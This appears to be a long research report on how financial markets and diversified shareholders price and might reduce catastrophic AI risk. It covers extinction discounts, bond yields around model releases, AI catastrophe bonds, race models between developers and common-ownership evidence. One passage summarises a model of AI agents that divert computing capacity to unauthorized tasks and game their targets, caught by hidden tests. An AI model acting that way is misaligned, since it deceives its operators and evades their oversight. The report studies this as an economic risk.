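In the second row, the bond is worth 0.99 × $100 plus 0.01 × 8 × $100, and the share is worth 0.99 × $100 plus 0.01 × 8 × $50. Both prices rise, because people who fear poverty want to save. But the share is now almost 4% cheaper than the bond, although its expected payment is only 0.5% lower. The extra discount is a risk premium, which compensates investors for holding an asset that does badly when they most need money. Extinction creates no such premium, because nobody would be alive to spend the bond's $100, so it would be worth no more than the share's zero.

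In 2006, the economist Robert Barro used survivable disasters to explain why shares have historically earned so much more than safe bonds. He counted the twentieth-century economic collapses in which a country's output per person fell by at least 15%, mainly during the two world wars and the Great Depression. They happened in somewhat under 2% of country-years, and the largest fall was 64%. A small chance of a loss that size can justify a large premium, but only if there are survivors, as there were in all these disasters. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) therefore separates Barro's mechanism from extinction and assigns a value of zero to every payment after extinction.

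*Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen, combines both kinds of risk. Chen wrote the specification and had AI agents produce most of the paper. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half, but the fraction going to ordinary households halves, so their consumption falls by 25%. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to them. Listed AI companies do well in this event, so households pay extra for shares in them as partial insurance. If the yearly chance of the event is 1%, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares for 13.3 times.

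Suppose that one in five of these advances kills everyone. The multiple for AI shares drops to 20.5, and the multiple for other shares only to 12.0. The yearly risk of extinction is just 0.2%, but extinction replaces some of the cases in which AI shares would have helped impoverished households. In this model, fear of losing one's livelihood to AI can raise the price of AI shares, while fear of extinction lowers it. Chen points out that the NASDAQ, an index with many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That is consistent with the model, but also with AI companies earning more.

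### Do investors price AI risk?

In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so in either case borrowers would have to offer savers a higher rate. But real rates on thirty- to fifty-year borrowing were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

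In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate of consumption multiplied by risk aversion, and the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, risk aversion is 1 and there is no chance of extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if AI raises growth to 10%, or if growth stays at 2% and the yearly chance of extinction rises to 8%. A high rate would have shown that investors expected either rapid growth or a high risk of extinction, but not which.

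Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, people might save more now to afford them. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which investors differ and AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If something like this is right, low interest rates are weak evidence that investors expect little from AI.

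Later studies look at how bonds respond to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields around thirty dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, so it falls when the price rises. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

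To check whether this might be chance, they compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4% over a window of fifteen trading days on each side of a release, and 13% over thirty days on each side. The evidence was stronger for the 17 releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI, and there was no clear change around the other 13. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia mostly moved as usual around both groups.

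Under a standard model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It seems odd that good news about AI progress would lower either one. The total is also implausibly large. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the first version of the study implies a fall of about 3 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome over the releases of 2023 and 2024. Unless other news raised that chance again between releases, investors must have believed at the start of 2023 that it was at least 3%.

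Björkegren then added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open releases and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the change across all releases was roughly zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, though that distinction is central to the later paper by Andrews and Farboodi. With so few releases and so much other news in the same weeks, both patterns could be coincidences.

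Yields could also fall for less dramatic reasons. AI may direct more income to wealthy households, which save a lot of it and buy safe bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields reveal pessimism about growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss related work in which good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, making its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this last explanation.

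### Doom and abundance look alike

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) considers two extreme outcomes: "doom", in which AI kills everyone, and "bliss", in which it ends material scarcity. An extra dollar is worth nothing in either case, because people are dead or already have everything they could want. A higher chance of either outcome therefore lowers today's price of every future payment in the same way, so an investor cannot tell from any price which outcome other investors expect. Unlike other results in this work, this one does not depend on thirty dates.

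Researchers can sometimes use prices to distinguish a change in the chance of doom or bliss from ordinary changes in the economy. If only that chance changes, two bonds that pay on the same date should change in price by the same percentage. Andrews and Farboodi compared normal government bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that, at maturities of nine years and more, the normal bonds gained relative to the protected ones around model releases. So something else must have changed, perhaps expected inflation, though the chance of an extreme outcome may have changed too.

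*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. The firms need future customers to recover this spending, and the paper notes that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is therefore good evidence that managers expect AI to be profitable if all goes well. It may not show how likely they think extinction is, because a manager who sees a 10% chance of extinction and enormous profits otherwise might build the same data centres as one who sees no danger.

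A universal owner therefore can't learn the probability of extinction from the market and, like everyone else, has to estimate it from evidence about AI.

### Pricing is not prevention

Suppose investors could observe the probability of extinction and priced it perfectly. Suppose also that the S&P 500 is worth $68 trillion, including a developer worth $1 trillion. The developer releases a model that adds $50 billion to its profits and 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Every company loses 0.1% of its value, which is $1 billion for the developer and $67 billion for the rest. The developer's market value still rises by $49 billion, so its managers would see a successful launch even though the owners of the whole index would be $18 billion poorer.

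Normally, a falling share price can discipline a company, because it makes new capital more expensive and puts the managers' jobs at risk. Here the discount affects all companies alike, so the developer has no more trouble raising money than any other company. The fall would also be hard to notice, because the index often moves by 1% in a day for unrelated reasons, ten times the fall in this example. Investors who did notice could sell their shares, but the buyers would then bear the same risk.

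The same point holds in Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing capacity to unauthorized tasks, where people survive the loss. Investors price the loss but take its probability as given. Pinter identifies three effects of installing more capacity that they ignore. The extra capacity raises demand for workers and therefore wages, which makes useful work less profitable and gives agents more reason to divert capacity. A greater risk of loss also lowers the expected profit from useful work, but not the agents' reward for unauthorized tasks. Finally, more diversion makes the loss more likely. In one numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 in units of welfare and brings society only 0.141, and the best level of capacity is 14% below what investors choose.

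The price of a company's dividends may not reflect this risk. In Pinter's main model, risk aversion is 1, so a disaster that halves everyone's income doubles the value of an extra dollar. The disaster also halves dividends, so the two effects cancel. For given levels of current consumption and normal output, future dividends are therefore worth the same whether the probability of disaster is 1% or 50%. With extinction the effects would not cancel, because nobody would be left to value the dividends. Prices would fall, but each small investor would still have no influence over the probability.

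A large enough owner would have some influence, though Pinter does not model one. The closest case is a single controller that directs the AI agents of many companies. This controller takes into account that diversion endangers the income of all the companies, which encourages restraint, but also that useful work raises the wages they pay, which encourages diversion. An owner of every company might have similarly mixed motives, since higher wages reduce the profits of its whole portfolio.

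Pinter's results suggest that a diversified shareholder could ask all companies to move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, such as hidden tests that catch agents gaming their targets. This would make people better off, because diversion would fall without any loss of useful output. No single company can achieve this reduction in the common risk by itself. Demanding more verification at the same capacity doesn't always help, because it also raises wages and so makes useful work less profitable.

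### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, which would tie the price of risk to each developer's conduct. Insurers already use these bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, who put money into a separate legal entity that keeps it in safe assets. The investors receive a high yearly payment, called a coupon, and lose some or all of their money if a disaster specified in the contract occurs. With an AI bond, the developer would pay the coupon, and the investors' money would cover damage from an event such as an AI-run cyberattack on a power grid.

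The coupon would depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so that careless developers paid more. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, they would also demand a premium of four to six times that expected loss, bringing the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million in bonds. AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

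This would be enough for some lawsuits or a moderately serious cyberattack, but it is tiny compared with the losses from the catastrophes in this report. Even $5 billion is less than 0.02% of the $30 trillion that listed companies lost in the earlier example of an economic collapse. If humanity went extinct, the bonds would compensate nobody. Buyers would not ask for a higher coupon for that risk, because every other investment would be just as worthless.

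The incentive for safety would also be weak at this size. If $500 million were divided equally among five developers, each would have $100 million of cover. Falling from the best safety score to the worst might raise a developer's coupon from 10% to 14%, costing it $4 million a year. That would not deter it from a release worth even $50 million. Governments could strengthen the incentive by requiring much more cover as a condition of a licence, an option AI Frontiers mentions, but most of the pressure would then come from the law.

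Drafting the contract is also difficult. If investors pay only after a court rules, victims may wait for years. If they pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, the money arrives quickly, but the payment may not match the harm. Under a third design, investors pay once losses across the industry exceed a threshold. This avoids arguments over blame but lets a careless developer share the cost with careful ones.

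Universal owners are poor candidates to buy the bonds. AI Frontiers acknowledges that an event severe enough to trigger a payout, unlike most hurricanes, would probably also cause AI shares to fall. An owner of the whole market would therefore lose on the bonds and its shares at the same time. The safety index, and the audits and disclosures needed to compile it, may be more useful to such an owner because they would provide evidence about individual developers that share prices do not.

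### When prevention is the only protection

People usually have less reason to prevent a loss if they can insure against it. In an extension of Chen's model, for example, households can halt AI development by permanently giving up 1% of their consumption. If AI transforms the economy without causing extinction, households have a 70% chance of gaining and a 30% chance of losing. Very cautious households halt development if they cannot buy shares in the private companies that would profit. If they can buy shares, and so share in the gains either way, they let development continue. Chen warns that the general proposition behind this example fails as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out.

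Since investors can neither spread nor insure extinction risk, they can reduce their losses only by making extinction less likely. Friedman's case for asset owners as guardians against AI disaster relies on this argument. The extinction discount can be used to estimate what lowering the risk would be worth. Reducing a permanent yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% raises the price in the earlier example from $80 to $81.63, about 2%. A pension fund with $300 billion would gain about $6 billion. Eliminating a one-time 0.1% risk of extinction would be worth $300 million to the same fund.

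The argument shows that owners have no alternative to prevention, but not that they will value it highly. With risk aversion of 3, people would give up about 1.5% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing half of it, which is three times their expected loss. An investor who cares only about money has no such reason to pay extra to avoid extinction, and values prevention only at the portfolio's expected loss. Extinction is so much worse because of the lives lost, which Jones's figures imply are worth about fifty times as much as the shares.

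The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on which others remain. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe whose prevention looks worthwhile by itself, both for this reason and because each project leaves people with less to spend on the next. For example, if AI is the only threat and adds 1% a year to the extinction discount, removing the AI risk raises share prices by 25%. If nuclear war or a pandemic adds another 1% a year, removing the AI risk raises them by only 20%, because humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit.

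Investors might also leave the work to others. A fund manager whose clients judge performance against an index has especially little reason to act, because reducing the risk would raise the index too. But a large owner can have enough at stake to act alone. Removing a 0.1% chance of extinction is worth $68 billion to the owners of the S&P 500. A saver with $100,000 in an index fund would gain $100, but an investor with 1% of the S&P 500 would gain $680 million and should be willing to spend $20 million on a campaign with a 3% chance of success.

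## Would shared owners want AI developers to stop racing each other?

In theory, shared owners would want AI developers to stop racing, because an investor with equal stakes in every developer gains nothing when one beats another but bears the risk that racing adds. Universal ownership could help most here because the owner loses so little from restraint. However, the theory only works well if managers value their rivals' profits almost as highly as their own, and there is little evidence that they do. The largest listed AI companies have many investors in common, and several of these companies own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet their spending on AI has kept rising.

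### A race between two developers

Most safety measures cost a universal owner money, because it shares in the profit that the developer gives up, but stopping a race can cost it nothing. If a developer releases a model early and takes $10 billion of business from a rival, an investor with 1% of both companies gains $100 million on one and loses $100 million on the other. Any added risk of catastrophe leaves the investor worse off.

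A simple model shows how this might affect what developers do. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize V, such as the profits from dominating the AI market. Each can go safe or fast. If only one goes fast, it wins for certain. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each developer that goes fast adds p to the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens, nobody earns V. With a prize of $100 billion and p at 10%, the expected profits are as follows.

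| | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes safe | $50 billion each | A nothing, B $90 billion |
| A goes fast | A $90 billion, B nothing | $40 billion each |

A earns $40 billion more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and expect $40 billion each, although they would expect $50 billion each if neither raced. Someone who owns both companies expects $100 billion if neither races, $90 billion if one does and $80 billion if both do. This owner wants neither to race, however small p is.

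But managers make the decision, so it matters how much they care about the rival's profit. Suppose each manager maximizes their own company's profit plus w times the rival's. Then w is 0 if the companies have no shareholders in common, and 1 if every shareholder owns equal stakes in both and the managers serve them faithfully.

If B goes safe, A's manager values going safe at V/2 + wV/2 and going fast at (1 − p)V. Fast is better when

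1 − p > (1 + w)/2, or p < (1 − w)/2.

If B goes fast, A's manager values going safe at w(1 − p)V, since B wins, and going fast at (1 + w)(1 − 2p)V/2. Fast is better when

(1 + w)(1 − 2p) > 2w(1 − p).

Multiplying out gives 1 + w − 2p − 2pw > 2w − 2pw. The pw terms cancel, which again gives p < (1 − w)/2.

With separate owners, both developers race unless each adds at least a 50% chance of catastrophe. That threshold falls to 25% when w is 0.5, and to zero when w is 1. This is a large effect, but when the danger is small, the race stops only if w is close to 1. For example, if each fast developer adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, w must be at least 0.98.

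The model so far leaves out the rest of the portfolio. Suppose a catastrophe also costs other companies H, and managers also give this loss weight w. The threshold becomes (1 − w)V/(2(V + wH)). If H is thirty times V, including it lowers the threshold from 45% to 11% when w is 0.1, and from 25% to 1.6% when w is 0.5. Most of the restraint therefore comes from concern for unrelated companies rather than for the rival.

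### When waiting does not reduce the risk

In this model, a developer that goes safe lowers the total risk even if its rival races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race in which going safe does not lower the risk if the rival races. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader takes the whole prize V. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that does harm D to each player, regardless of who deployed it.

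The leader therefore expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose I is $100 billion, π is 90% and D is $10 trillion. The players deploy once the prize exceeds $111 billion, but the leader expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds $1.22 trillion, and the two players together expect one only if it exceeds $2.33 trillion. Tan calls the range between $111 billion and $1.22 trillion the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger D widens this region because it raises the prize the leader needs to expect a gain, but not the prize at which players deploy.

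Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, which have no shareholders, but the same equations could describe companies. If L is the leader's payoff and F the follower's, a manager who gives weight w to the rival's payoff compares L + wF from leading with F + wL from following. The difference is (1 − w)(L − F), which has the same sign as L − F for any w below 1. The threshold for deploying therefore stays at $111 billion, and partial common ownership brings no restraint, although it brought some in the first model. When w is exactly 1, the manager no longer cares who leads and deploys only if it is worthwhile for both companies, which raises the threshold to $2.33 trillion.

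The two models differ on whether one developer's caution prevents a dangerous release or only changes who makes it. Real cases probably lie in between. If a rival is a month behind with an equally dangerous system, caution achieves little unless the rival waits too. An owner of both companies could ask them both to wait, which neither company's manager can arrange alone. But an owner who coordinates competitors invites antitrust suits of the kind fund managers already face.

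Acting early may help. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 RAND Corporation model in which players choose, before the race begins, whether to cooperate. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Common ownership can even speed up a race if each developer thinks its own system is the safer one. Tan shows that this belief raises the value of leading by D times the perceived difference in safety. If a manager thinks their own system has a 90% chance of being safe and the rival's has an 85% chance, the extra incentive is $500 billion in the example. A manager with w at 1 also counts the rival's losses, which doubles the incentive to $1 trillion. The owner would be right to want the safer developer to go first, but both managers may believe their own system is safer, so the owner would need its own evidence.

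One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive about 48% of it for the players to wait as long as they should. A common owner already shares in the prize whoever wins, but the managers who decide when to deploy do not.

### Gains from speed and rivals outside the portfolio

A universal owner doesn't care which developer wins, but it may still want them all to move fast, because it also owns their suppliers and customers. When Amazon buys Nvidia's chips to keep up with Google, a shareholder who owns both Amazon and Nvidia gets some of that money back through Nvidia.

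Suppose each fast developer adds $300 billion to the expected value of the rest of the portfolio, V is $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost other companies $30 trillion. Then, even with w at 1, each developer should go fast if p is below about 1%. The owner therefore objects to a fast race only if it considers the race too dangerous.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) makes a more general version of this point. When one industry expands, customers can buy more for their money, and companies in other industries benefit. An investor who owns only the competitors in one industry wants them to produce less and charge more, but one who owns the whole economy may want them to produce more and charge less.

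In their model, a company's markup is the part of its price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit. For a small industry it is

(s + (1 − s)λ₁ − λ₂)/θ,

where s is the company's market share, λ₁ is the weight its managers give to rivals' profits, λ₂ is the weight they give to companies in other industries, and θ measures how readily customers switch to other industries' products. With two equal companies and θ at 3, the markup is 17% if managers ignore everyone else's profits. It rises to 33% if they value their rival's profits as much as their own, and falls to zero if they value every company's profits equally. Barbara Novick, then a vice chairman of BlackRock, made the same argument in 2019, writing that index funds "own the whole market and do not benefit from lessened competition".

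The model doesn't include catastrophes, so its universal owner would want developers to sell more AI at lower prices. The owner would ask them to slow down only if its fear of catastrophe outweighed the benefit of cheaper, more plentiful AI.

Rivals outside the portfolio weaken the case further. Suppose that a third developer, perhaps a private or Chinese company, always goes fast, and that all fast developers are equally likely to win. If A and B both go safe, they lose. Without the outsider, their common owner wanted neither to race at any p. Now it wants at least one to race if p is below 50%, and both if p is below 17%. These thresholds leave out the rest of the portfolio, and they fall to 1.6% and 0.5% if a catastrophe would also destroy other holdings worth thirty times the prize. The outsider therefore gives the developers' managers a good reason to race, but gives an owner with large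 other holdings a much weaker one.

### Do managers work for their shareholders' portfolios?

Economists usually calculate w from who owns what. *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023) gives the standard formula, which is a ratio of two sums over A's shareholders. The numerator adds up each shareholder's control over A multiplied by their stake in B. The denominator adds up each shareholder's control over A multiplied by their stake in A.

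The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about control. Suppose an index fund manager holds 20% of both developers, and a founder who owns no part of B holds the other 80% of A. If control is proportional to shares, w is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. If millions of small investors hold that 80% instead, each has practically no control, and w is close to 1. The fund's stakes are the same in both cases, but the race threshold in the first model is 47% with the founder and almost zero with the small investors. If the fund held 30% of B in the second case, the formula would imply that A's manager values B's profit one and a half times as highly as A's own, which is hard to believe.

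Azar and Vives instead measure control by how often a shareholder's votes would decide an election. By this measure, someone with 51% of the votes has complete control, so w is zero in the founder example. Several AI companies have founders with this kind of control.

Gerardi and colleagues doubt that the formula describes how managers behave. Managers' pay usually depends on their own company's shares, and their shareholders hold different portfolios, so no single plan would suit them all. An index fund can't threaten to sell, and shareholders' votes rarely concern how a company competes. A fund manager would also take a risk by telling rival companies to compete less aggressively.

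Shared owners might weaken competition without giving managers any instructions. A 2023 paper by Antón and others suggests that these owners put less pressure on companies to tie managers' pay to performance, so managers compete less hard. Gerardi and colleagues reply that companies have increasingly tied pay to doing better than their peers, which is the opposite of what shared owners should want. The mechanism also seems badly suited to AI, because it relies on managers who would rather not compete hard, and the heads of the leading developers show little sign of that preference.

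Condon thinks fund managers have more influence over companies than they admit. Large investors deny that they can affect what companies produce or charge, but they advertise their success in getting oil companies to promise lower emissions, and those promises also limit supply. If investors can get such promises, it should be possible in principle for them to get an AI developer to promise to delay a dangerous model.

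The stakes are large if managers do respond. *A Tale of Two Networks* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2025) estimates that if American companies had maximized their shareholders' combined income in 2021, common ownership would have raised profits by $1.1 trillion and cost consumers $2.4 trillion. The net loss would be 13.2% of the total benefit that consumers and companies get from trade, or 3.5% in a version of the model where shareholders have less influence over managers. These estimates assume that common ownership affects competition, so they aren't evidence that it does.

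### Evidence from airlines and research spending

The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, which have many large shareholders in common. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) compared fares on the same routes as ownership changed, and found that fares rose where common ownership rose. This held even when counting only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which presumably had nothing to do with air fares. By the paper's measure, shared owners added ten times as much market concentration as antitrust authorities consider likely to increase market power.

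Other economists soon disputed this. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues, 2017) used the same data with a model of how airlines set prices and found no evidence that common ownership raises fares. The original measure also combines ownership with each airline's market share. If an airline becomes more popular on a route, its market share and fares may both rise, even if its shareholders have no influence. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) found that market shares, not ownership, accounted for the correlation. Azar and colleagues replied that this test was invalid, and that changes in ownership do predict changes in fares when ownership is properly separated from market share.

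Gerardi and colleagues side with the critics in their review. This is unsurprising, since all three had helped write critiques of the earlier work. They acknowledge that most published studies find some effect of common ownership. But many of these studies compare companies in different industries around the 2008 financial crisis, when some industries recovered faster than others for unrelated reasons. The reviewers identify two published studies that follow the methods they recommend. One found that common ownership reduces profits from insider trading, and the other found that it increases competition and product development.

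Even Azar's later work offers little hope that index funds soften competition. Azar and Vives reexamined the airlines, separating the Big Three fund managers from other shareholders. Common ownership was associated with higher fares when the owners were other shareholders and lower fares when they were the Big Three, though the Big Three result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. This is roughly what one would expect if universal owners want each industry to expand.

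Air fares are only loosely comparable to an AI race, which is mostly about research. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, examined research spending and patents at listed American companies. They distinguish two effects of one company's research on another: it may take the other's customers, so that an owner of both wants less of it, or the other may learn from it, so that the owner wants more. Common ownership was associated with less innovation among companies that sell similar products and more among companies that use similar technology. Overall, it was associated with less innovation at about half of the companies and more at the other half.

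AI developers use similar technology and compete with each other, so the theory doesn't predict clearly whether shared owners would want them to do less research. The evidence that common ownership causes changes in innovation is also weak. When Antón and colleagues looked only at ownership changes from the BlackRock merger, they found some evidence that common ownership increases innovation among companies with similar technology, but no robust evidence that it reduces innovation among competitors, which is the effect that would slow a race.

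The evidence is stronger for private companies with a few powerful investors. Antón and colleagues cite a 2022 study of drug start-ups, which found that venture capital funds with stakes in several competitors tend to hold back projects and withhold money from those that are behind. They also mention SoftBank's Vision Fund, which bought large stakes in competing ride-hailing companies and used its influence to reduce competition between them. Investors like these could probably slow an AI race if they wanted to. But they own little outside technology, so they have less to lose from a catastrophe than a pension fund does, and more to gain from higher prices.

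### Who owns whom in AI

An index fund that follows the S&P 500 owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. It has profited from their competition so far. According to Fortune (2026), seven stocks, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, produced just over half of the index's gains in 2025.

These companies also own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI in an October 2025 reorganization, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元*, 2026), although later investments may have diluted this stake. The journalist 张 reports that Amazon has since paid $50 billion for about 5% of OpenAI (*500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*). When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30%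 of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Nvidia and Microsoft bought smaller amounts at the same time.

An index fund's returns therefore depend somewhat on who wins. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of these listed technology companies but has no direct stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. If Google's models win, the fund receives 5% of the prize. If OpenAI wins, the fund receives 5% of Microsoft's and Amazon's combined 32% stake in OpenAI, or 1.6% of the prize. If Anthropic wins, the fund receives at least 1.4% through Amazon and Google. Buying Anthropic's newly listed shares would narrow the gap.

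A company that owns part of a competitor may also have less reason to race it, even without index funds. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes technology companies' stakes in AI developers as "clear hedges" on their own AI work. If Google's managers maximize Google's profit, its 13.4% stake in Anthropic means they put a weight (w) of 0.134 on Anthropic's profit. In the first model, that lowers Google's threshold for racing from 50% to 43%. Anthropic's threshold stays at 50%, because the model gives it no stake in Google. Google and Amazon also can't use their Anthropic shares to make Anthropic more cautious, because the shares carry no votes.

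The same companies have other reasons to want Anthropic to grow quickly. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and those companies keep a fee on each sale. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners are also its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to anticipate.

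Competition authorities mostly worry that such ties will reduce competition. Fortune (2024) reported that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had found an "interconnected web" of investments that might let a few technology companies shape AI markets in their own interests. Somewhat weaker competition might reduce the risk of catastrophe if companies used it to test their models for longer, but they could instead raise prices and keep the same release dates.

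### Has the race slowed?

Amazon owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it shows no sign of wanting AI developers to stop racing each other. In a shareholder proposal to Amazon, SOC Investment Group puts the company's capital spending at around $220 billion in 2026, most of it for AI, compared with $4.6 billion in 2015. Because Amazon owned about 5% of one leading developer and a large part of another, it might have left frontier models to them. Instead, in July 2026 it wound down most of its existing AI models to concentrate on frontier models, where its competitors were well ahead.

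Amazon also helped its competitors go faster. Of the $50 billion it promised OpenAI, $35 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or making a major AI breakthrough. Neither had happened when Amazon paid in full. Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the listing and added $10 billion when it took place. These investments reduce the loss to Amazon and Google if their own models fall behind, but they also pay for the chips that their competitors use to get ahead, and this second effect may well be larger.

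Shared ownership may still have some effect, since developers might have raced even faster without it. Nobody seems to have tested this. A study could check whether listed developers whose largest shareholders also own shares in competitors spend longer on safety tests before a release than private developers whose investors do not. But the comparison would be weak, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in many other ways.

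Some shareholders want AI companies to spend less. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its results for the third quarter of 2026, when its capital spending exceeded analysts' estimates by almost $19 billion. SOC Investment Group responded by asking Amazon to report what it earns on its data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI developers. The proposal doesn't mention safety or catastrophic risk. A shareholder with this complaint would be satisfied if Amazon spent less, or if it spent the same amount and won the race.

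## How much power do diversified owners have over frontier AI developers?

Diversified owners have little power over most of the companies that train frontier models. Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, a trust and the founders control Anthropic, a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Index funds and pension funds could outvote management at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which provide much of the industry's money and computing power. Even there, most shareholder proposals are only advisory. American regulators have also made it harder to get proposals onto a ballot and riskier for the largest fund managers to press a company for change.

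### Who elects the directors

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so control of a company depends mostly on who elects its directors. The table shows who elects them at frontier AI developers, as of early December 2026.

| Company | Stock market listing | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Listed, one vote per share | Shareholders as a whole |
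| Alphabet | Listed, with ten, one or no votes per share | The two founders, with 52.9% of the votes |
| Meta | Listed, with ten votes or one vote per share, and nonvoting shares due in January 2027 | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026, with five classes of share | A trust elects most of them, and the founders' single share decides the rest |
| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
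| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026, with extra votes for some shares | Elon Musk |

Diversified owners have the most power at the companies in the first row. The Big Three together hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft and of Nvidia, and somewhat less of Amazon, where Jeff Bezos has about a tenth of the votes. No founder at these companies can block a majority of the other shareholders.

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic do not let them run either company. Nvidia may offer shareholders more leverage, since nearly every American developer uses its chips. If shareholders persuaded Nvidia to sell its newest chips only to developers that pass independent safety tests, they would affect developers in which they have no votes. But Nvidia would lose sales, and its directors would have to defend the policy as good for Nvidia's own shares,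 because the Delaware court in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* held that directors owe their duty to the value of their own company's shares, not to shareholders' wider portfolios.

### How founders' votes hide what other shareholders think

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share than others. At both companies, the founders' shares carry ten votes each. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, puts the founders' stake at less than 20% of each company's economic value.

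Shareholders at both companies voted in 2026 on a proposal to give every share one vote. It received 31.2% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, which looks like a clear defeat. But the founders presumably voted against it. If they hold a fraction c of the votes and a proposal receives a fraction s, then support among everyone else is

s/(1 − c),

assuming that all the founders' votes went against it and that everybody voted. This gives 31.2/47.1, or 66%, at Alphabet and 26.5/39.2, or 68%, at Meta. So about two thirds of the outside votes favoured equal voting.

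The true figures are probably higher, because founders always vote and some outsiders don't. If only 80% of the outside votes were cast, support among outsiders who voted was 75% at Alphabet and 78% at Meta. As a rule of thumb, outsiders' support for a proposal is about twice the reported figure at Alphabet and two and a half times the reported figure at Meta. Even a proposal that every outsider supported could reach only 47.1% at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta.

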